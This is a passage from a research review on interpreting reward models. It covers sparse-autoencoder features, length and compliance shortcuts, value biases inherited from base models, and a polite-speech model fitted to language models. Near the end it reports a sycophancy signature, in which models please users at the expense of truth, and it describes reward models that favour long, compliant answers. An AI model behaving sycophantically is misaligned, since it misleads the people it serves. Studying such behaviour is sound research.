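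In the denoising test, the researchers removed the lowest-ranked pairs instead. Removing 4% raised the safety scores to 94.2 and 96.5, and SAFER beat both alternatives at every fraction they tried. But the gains are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. Reversing 0.5% of labels at random, which should not help, raised the smaller model's safety score by 0.9 points and its chat score by 2.5.

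These tests show that the features are good at finding pairs where safety decides the outcome, but they don't show how the reward model calculates its score. Ranking the pairs with GPT-4o-mini worked much worse, leaving safety at 91.9 after 5% of labels were reversed. A search for common refusal phrases would be a more demanding comparison, because it might find many of the same pairs without looking inside the model.

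In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues tested more directly whether a feature affects the score. They multiplied the activity of one feature, which GPT-4o associated with refusing harm and discouraging violence, by five. The scores of preferred answers rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. The increase in the safety pairs is evidence that the feature affects the score. The chat result is less informative because the feature may have been inactive in those answers, and multiplying zero activity by five leaves it at zero. Adding the feature to chat answers would show whether its effect depends on context.

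### Reward models made of features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* goes further by building the autoencoder into the reward model, in a design called SARM. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, discarded every later layer, and attached a reward head directly to the features. The score is then exactly a weighted sum:

$$r=\sum_i w_i f_i$$

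In the largest version, at most 192 of 65,536 features contribute to any one score. GPT-4o named the features from text that activated them. "Calculations and programming" had a weight of +0.00080, and "Harmful actions and advice" had a weight of −0.00088. Both signs match what most people would want.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model with more parameters. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features helped. But the layers beneath the encoder continued to change during preference training, so a feature could have come to respond to something new. The researchers named the features after that training, which only partly solves this problem, because an accurately named feature may still respond to a mix of unrelated concepts.

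To test whether one safety feature could be used to control the reward model's scores, the researchers multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for safe answers to safety prompts and barely changed elsewhere. Changing the weight cannot affect scores where the feature is inactive, so this result shows where the feature is active but adds little evidence about what it represents.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, used ready-made autoencoders for existing language models. They selected 128 features that were active more often in preferred answers and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. They then measured how far each hidden state lay along those 256 directions and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score. The table compares its accuracy with that of networks given other inputs:

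| Input | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activities of selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions did nearly as well as the selected ones, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected features are the ones that matter. When the researchers used each reward model to filter training data for a policy, the selected directions improved results by 0.3 to 1.2 points over the whole hidden state.

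For truthfulness, SparseRM's ten strongest features included four that the researchers connect with judging whether a statement is correct:

- concluding or summarising statements
- negation or disagreement
- joking, kidding, pranks and fooling
- wrong or untrue remarks

Only the last is close to truth in the theoretical sense, the fit between a statement and the world. The preference pairs came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A truthful answer often contradicts what the question suggests, so a feature for disagreement could predict the right answer without tracking truth. Testing the features on false denials, such as "No, Paris is not the capital of France", would distinguish disagreement from truth.

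### Length and compliance

Verhoeven and colleagues used both directions of search on the same reward models. Their list of 84 features produced the clearest evidence of shortcuts. When people preferred the longer or more complex answer, the reward models tended to predict this even for pairs outside their training data. When people preferred the simpler answer, the models predicted this much more accurately for pairs in their training data. Compliance and refusal showed a similar pattern. The models had evidently learned to score long, compliant answers highly and memorised many of the exceptions.

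In PRISM, differences in length and complexity had an average influence of 0.36 on success with unseen pairs and 0.15 with seen pairs. In Community Alignment, the figures were 0.20 and 0.10. The researchers probably exaggerated the memorisation by training for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after one. But memorising more exceptions would not explain why the models applied the length rule to unseen pairs.

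The researchers then trained an autoencoder with 32 features on the difference between the base model's hidden states for the two answers. The autoencoder also learned to predict how much each pair depended on memorisation, so the search was not entirely free of labels. In PRISM, long, neutral, compliant answers marked the pairs that were easy for the reward models, while brief preferred answers, sometimes a single word, marked those they had to memorise. The autoencoder also found the length shortcut, but the researchers had already put length on their list because of warnings in earlier studies.

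A theory-based probe could easily have missed this. A probe for whether a comment is praise, or for what a listener infers from it, doesn't measure length. The usual controls might even hide the shortcut, because they subtract the effect of length from the probe target.

Researchers can use theory to find shortcuts by predicting when the score should stay the same. Grice's principle that speakers should say no more than they need to implies that repetition should not make an answer better. A researcher could add two sentences that repeat a correct one-sentence answer and compare the scores. If the score rises, the reward model diverges from the theory. The same method works for compliance, with requests that differ only in whether helping would cause harm.

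But someone has to think of each test. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models favoured particular language models' answers and had picked up signs of which recruitment wave a user belonged to, and no theory of human values would have led a researcher to test for either.

### Names, splits and mergers

An autoencoder produces numbered features, and another language model usually names them by reading text that activates them. The name may describe what activates a feature but not what the feature does. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these two descriptions in language models and found that the descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features the researchers could interpret reliably.

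SAFER contains two examples of features whose descriptions don't match the answers they are more active in. Its top-ranked feature is more active in preferred answers, yet GPT-4o described it as harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. The other is more active in rejected answers, although both GPT-4o and a human described it as being about avoiding harm. One of the rejected answers that activated it is a refusal to explain how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The feature may therefore respond to cautious language in general, including needless refusals, which would explain why it is more active in rejected answers.

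Feature names can also be misleading if the text used to produce them is too narrow. In an early study of small language models, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues collected activity only from film reviews. GPT-4 then described 13 of 50 features in the base model as detecting sentiment about films, which the researchers considered very unlikely. More varied text would have shown whether those features responded to opinions on any subject.

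The features researchers find also depend on how they train the autoencoder. Marks and colleagues kept only features that appeared in two autoencoders of different sizes. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026), an autoencoder trained on reasoning sorted by reward separated good reasoning from bad, but mostly by whether the text looked like a completed solution. An autoencoder trained without reward information did not separate them at all.

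A single variable in a cognitive theory may correspond to several features in a reward model. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier study of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, found that adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. The researchers traced the effect to four features: one for "Thank you!", one for "No problem!" after thanks, one for the word "problem" in that phrase, and one for punctuation after thanks. A theory of politeness might need only one variable to cover all four. Removing the four features lowered the score but did not always cancel the whole gain, so other parts of the network also contributed.

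When one concept is split across several features, it is harder to find a theory's variable by looking for the single best match. Four of the 32 features that Verhoeven and colleagues found for PRISM described brief answers. They also had difficulty reproducing the features that Movva and colleagues had found with nearly the same method. Movva and colleagues found that larger dictionaries gave more redundant features and predicted choices hardly any better.

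The sparsity penalty can also merge variables that a theory treats as separate. Suppose refusal and politeness are two directions at right angles, and a polite refusal has a strength of 1 along each. Two separate features would have a total activity of 2. One feature pointing halfway between them could represent the same state with an activity of √2 ≈ 1.41, which would lower the penalty. An autoencoder with spare features may therefore use one for polite refusals. Its politeness feature would then be inactive on those answers, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the reward model does not represent their politeness.

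### What each search can miss

Searching from a theory misses whatever the theory leaves out. Searching from features avoids this problem, but it can miss variables that affect the score and account for little of the variation in the hidden states. In the example above, the reconstruction lost a direction with a strength of 0.4. If that direction's alignment with the reward head were 10, it would still change the score by 4 points. A pragmatic belief could be such a variable, which is also why a similarity matrix can miss it.

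A list of features also lacks the equations that connect a theory's variables. An autoencoder might find one feature for "blue is good" and another for a broken button, but finding them would not show whether the network combines them as a pragmatic listener would. Testing this requires prompts on which rival theories make different predictions, and interventions on the features.

The two searches can be combined. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, start from the expectation that rewording a text without changing its meaning should not reverse a preference. When it does, they treat the reversal as a failure and use autoencoders to look for the features responsible, so they don't have to guess the cause in advance.

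The broken-button prompts could serve the same purpose in SARM. A researcher could record every feature's activity and look for features that follow the pragmatic listener's belief. Even if none of the 65,536 features were related to the belief, about 3,300 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. The researcher should select features on half of the prompts and test them on the other half, which should use different objects and wording. The researcher should also train a linear probe on the full hidden state, which could find the belief even if the autoencoder had split it across many features or dropped it.

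## Psychological dimensions of value in reward models

Psychologists have sorted human values into a few broad dimensions and compiled lists of words that express each one. A researcher can use a reward model to score these words as answers to a question and see which dimensions score highest, without knowing where in the network to look. Christian and colleagues developed the scoring method in their 2025 study of ten public reward models, then combined it with the word lists in 2026.

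### Scoring every token

In a method called exhaustive token search, the researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", supplied each token in the vocabulary as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score. Six of the reward models started from Meta's Llama 3 language models, which have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The other four started from Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000. These tokens include word fragments, pieces of code, emoji and words in many languages.

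Because the method scores every possible answer of a given length, the result does not depend on which answers a researcher thought to try, but the method is practical only for very short answers. Covering every two-token answer with the Gemma vocabulary would take about 65 billion scores per question.

Rankings differed even between two small reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest and also favoured "sonder", the realisation that strangers' lives are as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model put "freedom" first and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model ranked slurs and words for violence lowest, while the Llama-based model's lowest-ranked items were mostly fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, perhaps because those words often appear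 in rejected answers.

### Framing effects and common words

The researchers used a dictionary that rates words from −5 to +5 for sentiment to test how sensitive the models' scores were to positive and negative words. When the question asked for the greatest thing, eight of the ten models gave scores that changed more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. Nine models did so when it asked for "the best thing ever". When it asked for "the worst thing ever", the pattern reversed on average, and five models were more sensitive to differences among negative words.

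Christian and colleagues compare this with a framing effect in people. Suppose one holiday has striking attractions and serious drawbacks, and another is unremarkable in both respects. People tend to choose the first when asked which they prefer, but also when asked which they would cancel, because the second question draws attention to its drawbacks.

The resemblance is loose. The holiday result is surprising because people give conflicting answers about the same two options. The reward models' scores do not conflict in this way, since "love" is a sensible answer to one question and "war" to the other. A model that makes fine distinctions among sensible answers and gives similar low scores to the rest would show the same change in sensitivity. A closer test would be to describe the two holidays to a reward model and check whether it scores the same one higher as the answer to both questions.

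"Best" and "worst" are not simple opposites for these models, since code fragments scored poorly on both questions and "depends" scored well on both. The researchers also note that annotators usually choose the better of two answers, never the worse, which could leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers.

More common words also tended to score higher. After controlling for sentiment, this pattern was statistically significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The researchers compare it to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have encountered often. The pattern probably comes from the base model, which learned to predict common words more often and may have passed some of that tendency on to the reward model.

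### Comparison with human rankings

The researchers took an independent measure of human values from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two Wikipedia entries and pick the one they rank higher. The data contain about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users among 7,530 entries. The Kendall correlation between the human ranking and a reward model's ranking averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.29 means that the two rankings put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between one reward model's ranking and another's averaged 0.55, which means they agreed on about 78% of pairs.

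| Entry | Human rank | Average model rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Another ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM's top item was the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Harmlessness training may explain the low ranks for sex and identity groups, if it led the models to avoid subjects that often appear in unsafe answers.

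The moderate correlation is hard to interpret because the users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and a person might rank "Universe" first for its importance without calling it the greatest thing. The website provides no data on individual users, so nobody can estimate a noise ceiling by checking how well two groups of them would agree. A single human ranking also hides differences between people. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle examined opinions on controversial topics and found that reward models were poorly aligned with several demographic groups.

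### How much the base model explains

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used representational similarity analysis to find out what makes two reward models alike. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, they compared a matrix of correlations between each pair of models' token rankings with a matrix marking which pairs shared a base model. They found that the base model explained 27% of the variance in token-rank differences, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.52.

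A regression in the 2025 study complicates this result. The base model, developer, number of parameters and position on the RewardBench leaderboard each predicted similarity on their own, but when the researchers combined them, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the effect. The final regression explained 80% of the variance, with a coefficient of 0.69 for leaderboard position and 0.05 for the base model.

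Leaderboard position and base model are difficult to separate in this sample because, in all nine pairs of models within three places of each other on the leaderboard, both models came from the same family. Leaderboard position would also have an artificial advantage if the regression included the diagonal of each matrix, where each model is compared with itself. No two models had the same position, so similarity in position reaches its maximum only on the diagonal. The 27% is therefore good evidence that the base model is associated with the rankings, but a poor estimate of how much it affects them.

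### Agency and communion

The 2026 study described these differences using a psychological theory now called the Big Two. In 1966, the psychologist David Bakan distinguished agency, a person's existence as an individual, from communion, their participation in something larger. The word list for agency includes "success", "ability" and "freedom", and the list for communion includes "love", "family" and "friendship". Experts compiled and validated the lists for research on people's language before anyone applied them to reward models.

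The researchers asked 54 versions of the question. They combined three adjectives, three endings such as "ever" and "of all time", and three ways of requesting a single word, which gave 27 positive questions and 27 negative ones. For each question, each of the ten reward models ranked 263 words for the Big Two and 2,040 for five moral foundations. The researchers then compared the median rank of each group of words.

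On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On negative questions, both differences reversed. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, ranged from 0.40 to 0.43. The differences are consistent, but the two families overlap considerably. If both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

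The contrast is also relative, since both groups of models favoured communion over agency in their highest-scoring tokens. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens that both vocabularies contain, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

### Moral foundations

The second set of lists came from Moral Foundations Theory, in a version with five kinds of moral concern. The table shows which family ranked each group of words higher:

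| Words | Positive questions | Negative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

The negative questions are a useful check because a model that values care should rank words for it high as the greatest thing and low as the worst thing. The results for care, agency and communion fit this pattern. Those for authority, loyalty and sanctity don't, because the same family ranked these words higher on both kinds of question. It may tend to score certain words highly whatever the question, so these results are weak evidence about moral values.

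The pattern does not follow the theory's two groups either. On positive questions, Gemma-based models ranked care higher but not fairness, which is in the same group. In the other group, they ranked loyalty and sanctity higher but not authority.

The fairness list may also combine ideas that a more recent version of the theory separates. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) represents each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of moral foundations, with equality and proportionality in place of fairness. Equality concerns equal treatment and outcomes, while proportionality concerns rewarding people according to merit. If one model family favours equality and the other proportionality, a single fairness list could hide both differences.

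### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If reward models inherit their different treatment of agency and communion words from the models they start from, those models should already show the difference. The researchers therefore examined the probabilities that two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 nouns as answers to the same questions. The Llama model ranked agency words higher on positive questions, the Gemma model ranked communion words higher, and both differences reversed on negative questions. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had only learned to predict text.

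The researchers also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually penalise the policy for moving too far from the model it started as. The ideal result is a policy π₂ that reweights the starting model π₁ by the reward:

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\propto\pi_1(y\mid x)\exp\{r(x,y)/\beta\}$$

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

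$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where *c*(*x*) is the same for every answer to a prompt. This formula gives an implicit reward that would turn one model into the other, even if no developer ever trained them that way.

A problem arises with tokens that neither model would ever write. If Gemma gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁹, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, a huge implicit reward for nonsense. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, *p* and *q*:

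$$\text{score}=\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

The nonsense token now scores about 0.000000003. A word with a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama scores 0.3 × 1.61 ≈ 0.48. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority. Those words had the ten highest scores for the difference between the copy and the original.

When tokens were scored on the change from the small Gemma model to the small Llama model, "Freedom" ranked highest out of more than 85,000, and "Love" ranked second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap mostly grew with model size. However, this measure gives more weight to each model's most probable answers, so the result mainly confirms that the two families differ in their most probable words.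 The comparison of 82 nouns is better evidence for a difference along the whole dimension.

Reward models do not inherit every preference of their base models. In the 2025 study, "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" were among the most probable answers of the pretrained Gemma models, but not among the top answers of the instruction-tuned or reward models.

### How much preference training removes

Public reward models differ in size and training as well as base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, the researchers trained their own reward models from instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings for both. They trained on either about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork or 13,000 to 106,000 from Unified Feedback, and saved each model every 1,000 steps.

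In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four, and then stabilised about a third of the way through training. As it narrowed, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". The data source made little difference to the final gap, but the quantity of data mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap.

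That number may not apply to other models. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the resulting reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the Llama-based model did not narrow during the Skywork run, and remained after training on 106,000 pairs from the other source.

A large gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based versions of another developer's reward models after training on more than 630,000 pairs. These models use regularisation, which keeps the base model's next-token layer and penalises changes that harm its ability to write text. Regularisation may therefore preserve inherited values, but the researchers did not train matching models without it.

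Their training method may also have preserved some of the gap. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Training all the weights might remove more of the gap with the same data. Christian and colleagues also mention a similar lasting effect of the base model on policies, which the next section covers.

### Why the same feedback can leave different values

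Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that many reward functions fit the same preference comparisons, however large the dataset. Few annotators choose between "love" and "freedom" as answers, so a reward model's scores for these words depend on how it generalises from other pairs.

That generalisation depends on the initial hidden states. Suppose training on ordinary conversations gives two reward models the same head, with weights (1, 0.5). In the first, "love" has the hidden state (2, 1) and "freedom" has (1, 2), so their scores are 2.5 and 2. In the second, the base model gave the two words the opposite hidden states, so the scores are reversed. Neither model was trained on a comparison between the two words, and both may fit their training data equally well.

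Alternatively, reward models may give some credit to answers that are probable under their base model. Good answers are usually fluent, so preference training could reward a hidden feature that tracks probability. This would explain why common words score higher and why each reward model tends to give high scores to the same words its base model favours. It would also fit a finding, cited by Fein and colleagues, that reward models rank text from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average. Researchers could test this by subtracting the part of each score that the base model's probabilities predict. If the gap between agency and communion disappeared, the reward models would have inherited a preference for probable answers, with no separate representation of either value.

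### Limits of one-word answers

All of this evidence is of the first grade, because it concerns scores and word probabilities, not hidden states. One-word answers are also unlike the answers that reward models learn from. The fully trained Qwen-based model gave its highest score to "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently a fragment of "MERCHANTABILITY", a word common in software licences. The word lists avoid such fragments, but their words are still scored out of context. A model that ranks "freedom" highly might give a long answer a low score for advising someone to put their own freedom before their family.

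Christian and colleagues partly checked longer answers with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. For the small Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring answers again featured love. But many of them were ungrammatical, and the researchers did not formally test the framing effect or the comparison with human rankings on longer answers. A stronger test would use pairs of ordinary answers that differ in one value, such as advice to take a job abroad for independence or to stay near relatives for closeness.

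### Separating inherited from learned features

A probe for communion could succeed in a reward model that learned nothing about communion from human feedback, because the base model may already contain such information. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from the hidden states of seven pretrained language models and their instruction-tuned versions. For each of five moral foundations, the researchers calculated a direction from short descriptions of moral violations, then tested it on human-labelled Reddit posts.

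For all 35 combinations of base model and moral foundation, directions in the model's hidden states separated relevant posts from comparison posts to a statistically significant degree. Some separations were weak. The lowest reported result was little more than a 55% chance of ranking a relevant post above a comparison post, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also chose the best layer for each combination, which makes the results look stronger. Later training had mixed effects. For example, it strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B but weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the directions to the hidden states shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire in 68 of 70 cases, but nobody has shown that the same directions affect a reward model's score.

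Probing the base model as well would not show where the score's use of a feature came from. A more informative design crosses two base models with two preference datasets, giving four reward models. In each one, the researcher finds a direction for agency, adds it to the hidden states, and measures the change in score as a fraction of the model's usual gap between preferred and rejected answers. The numbers here are invented:

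| Base model | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Changing the base model alters the effect by 0.4 and changing the dataset alters it by 0.1, so most of the difference in how these reward models treat agency would come from the base model. If changing the dataset had the larger effect, the preference data would be the main source. Nobody can tell from this design where a trait shared by all four models comes from, because it could come from something common to both base models or to both datasets.

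Another approach is to use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several related models at once so that they share a dictionary of features. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses one to compare a base language model with versions trained on supervised examples or by reinforcement learning. Supervised training introduced many features specific to the new model, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved and reweighted shared ones. A crosscoder trained on a base model and its reward model could show whether preference training creates a feature for communion or changes the strength of an existing one.

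A feature that a reward model inherits from its base model may still represent human values, because people wrote most of the text that base models learn from. But those people are not the annotators whose judgements the developer collected. A probe target fitted to the annotators' choices could therefore fail in a reward model that contains the same psychological dimension but weights it as the base model did.

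## The polite-speech model and communicative intent in language models

The word lists in the previous section show which values a reward model scores highly when nothing competes with them, but values often conflict in conversation. Someone whose friend has baked a terrible cake can tell the truth, spare the friend's feelings, or look for words that do some of both. A cognitive science theory of this choice assigns a number to each aim, and researchers have fitted it to language models' answers. Others have searched language models' hidden states for what the writer of a message wants from the reply, which is closely related.

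### A model of polite speech

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, extend the rational speech act model to a speaker with three aims, each with its own utility:

- Informational utility is high when the words reveal the speaker's true opinion.
- Social utility is high when the words suggest a favourable opinion, which makes the listener feel good.
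- Presentational utility is high when the words make the speaker look the way she wants to look, such as honest, kind or both.

Presentational utility requires a listener who wonders about the speaker's motives. The model therefore includes a simpler speaker for that listener to reason about, who wants only to inform and to be kind:

$$P_{S_1}(u\mid s,\phi)\propto\exp\{\alpha[\phi\log P_{\text{lit}}(s\mid u)+(1-\phi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{lit}}[V\mid u]]\}$$

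Here *s* is the speaker's opinion of the cake in stars, *u* is what she says, and *V* is how much the listener values that opinion, which the researchers set equal to the rating itself. A speaker with φ = 1 only informs, and one with φ = 0 is only kind. The pragmatic listener infers the opinion and the motive together:

$$P_{L_1}(s,\phi\mid u)\propto P_{S_1}(u\mid s,\phi)\,P(s)\,P(\phi)$$

The polite speaker anticipates what this listener will conclude:

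$$P_{S_2}(u\mid s)\propto\exp\{\alpha[\omega_{\text{inf}}\log P_{L_1}(s\mid u)+\omega_{\text{soc}}\,\mathbb{E}_{L_1}[V\mid u]+\omega_{\text{pre}}\log P_{L_1}(\phi\mid u)-C(u)]\}$$

The three weights ω add up to 1, and *C* is a small penalty for longer phrases. In this last equation, φ is the balance between being informative and being kind that the speaker wants to project. It can differ from her actual balance, which depends on the weights.

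### "Not amazing" for a one-star cake

Suppose a cake can deserve one, three or five stars, and the listener thinks these equally likely. After hearing "terrible", a literal listener gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. After "amazing" the probabilities are the other way round, and after "not amazing" they are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The pragmatic listener considers three equally likely speakers: one who only informs, one who is only kind, and a balanced one with φ = 0.5. With α = 3 and no cost for length, the listener concludes:

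| Words | Probability of one star | Expected stars | Probability that the speaker is balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| "not amazing" | 0.37 | 2.3 | 0.40 |
| "amazing" | 0.18 | 3.6 | 0.32 |

For a one-star cake, the informational utility is the logarithm of the first number in each row, the social utility is the second number, and the presentational utility is the logarithm of the third.

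A speaker who puts a weight of 0.6 on informing, 0.4 on kindness and none on appearances prefers "amazing", which has a total utility of 0.44, compared with 0.40 for "terrible" and 0.30 for "not amazing". If she puts half her weight on looking balanced and keeps the rest in the same proportion, "not amazing" has the highest utility, at −0.31, compared with −0.34 for "amazing" and −0.41 for "terrible". This is because a listener who hears "amazing" suspects she is only being kind, while one who hears "terrible" suspects she only wants to inform. The differences are small, so she says "not amazing" only 38% of the time.

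The weights are easy to misread because the utilities have different ranges. In this example, a weight of 0.5 on presentation changes the comparison between two phrases by at most 0.14, while a weight of 0.2 on kindness can change it by 0.53.

### What people said

Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people what a speaker would say about work that deserved between zero and three hearts. The choices were "terrible", "bad", "good", "amazing" and their negations. The speaker's stated goal was to be informative, kind, or both. People chose negations more often when the speaker had both goals and the work was bad. For the worst work, they strongly preferred "not terrible" and "not bad", although both are literally false. "Not amazing" therefore illustrates the theory better than it represents what people typically chose.

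The full model explained 97% of the variation in people's choices. A model without social utility explained 96%, but the researchers also used Bayes factors, which penalise needless flexibility, and these favoured the full model by at least 50,000 to one. The best-fitting values were:

| Speaker's goal | ω for informing | ω for kindness | ω for presentation | Projected φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
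| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The weights depend on which other utilities the model includes. For speakers with both goals, the weight on informing rises from 0.36 to 0.64 if the model omits social utility, and to 0.54 if it omits presentational utility instead, even though people's answers are the same in all three cases.

### Fitting the model to language models

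In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave these scenarios to language models, with a scale of one to five stars instead of zero to three hearts. In one, a baker asks an expert how a cake tasted, and the language model picks one of the eight phrases. Across three framings, the expert was a third person, the user or the language model itself.

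For each star rating, they converted the share of answers that went to each phrase into a count out of 104, so a share of 0.323 became 34. They then used Bayes' rule to find the parameters Θ (φ, α and the three weights) that made these counts *M* probable:

$$P(\Theta\mid M)\propto P(\Theta)\prod_{i,j}P_{S_2}(u_i\mid s_j;\Theta)^{M_{ij}}$$

The researchers started by treating every parameter setting as equally likely. To measure what the phrases literally meant to each language model, they asked it separately whether the expert thought the cake was, for example, "not good". They dropped the penalty for longer phrases because choosing a long phrase from a list takes no more effort than choosing a short one.

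The fitted parameters had an average squared error of 0.03 on held-out answers from commercial models, compared with 0.06 for random parameters. The fit therefore captures something, but random parameters are a weak baseline. Yoon and colleagues compared seven versions of their theory, whereas Murthy and colleagues fitted only the full version to language models.

The human values are also only a rough baseline, because social utility is measured in rating points and the five-star scale spans four points while the hearts scale spans three. A language model that behaved exactly like a person could therefore get a lower weight on kindness.

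### Reasoning effort and sycophancy

The commercial models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When given no instructions about goals, models that reasoned at length before answering projected more informativeness. On a scale from 0 to 1, φ was 0.228 higher with low reasoning effort than with no reasoning, and 0.211 higher with medium effort.

The reasoning models answered more informatively than their counterparts, but reasoning may not be the cause, because the answers without reasoning came from different models. The OpenAI comparison, for example, was between a version of GPT-4o and o4-mini. Within each company, low and medium reasoning effort were settings of the same model, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

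Prompts about goals had larger effects on language models than on people. Telling a model to be informative raised φ and the weight on informing, while telling it to make someone feel good lowered both and raised the weight on presentation.

Murthy and colleagues predicted that sycophancy, meaning pleasing a user at the expense of the truth, would appear as a low φ, a high weight on presentation, and low weights on informing and kindness. Such a speaker cares more about seeming kind than about how the listener feels. Models from all three companies showed this pattern when told to make someone feel good, most sharply between no reasoning and low reasoning effort.

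The part of this signature that separates seeming kind from being kind is hard to establish from answers alone. In the cake example, a speaker with only social utility says "amazing" 98% of the time, and a speaker who only wants to look kind says it almost always, so the fit must rely on small differences in how often they choose rare phrases. The language models were also following an instruction to flatter. Murthy and colleagues suggest testing the signature on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

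### Eight training runs

To see where these values come from, the researchers trained open models and fitted the theory at regular points during training. They combined two starting models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two preference datasets and two training methods. The HH-RLHF dataset puts more emphasis on harmlessness, and UltraFeedback puts more on truthfulness. One training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the other, PPO, the policy learned from the scores of ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 rating heads.

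In general, φ and the three weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model had the most lasting effect, as Christian and colleagues also found in reward models. Qwen had a higher weight on informing and a lower weight on presentation than Llama, whatever the dataset or method. Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on informing and less on kindness than training on HH-RLHF, but neither dataset made the two starting models' weights converge.

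The design may understate the effect of the data. Each model trained for one pass to imitate the preferred answers before the first measurement, so some of the dataset's influence had already occurred. In addition, ArmoRM scored the answers in all the PPO runs, so changing the dataset did not change the source of reward.

Zhao and Hawkins (2025) ran the same task independently in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* and found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with people's, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o. Small models often failed to do the multiple-choice task at all. Murthy and colleagues trained their small models further, which may have helped, but their test on held-out answers covered only the commercial models. Some of the weights in the training runs could therefore describe nearly arbitrary choices.

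### What the weights show about reward

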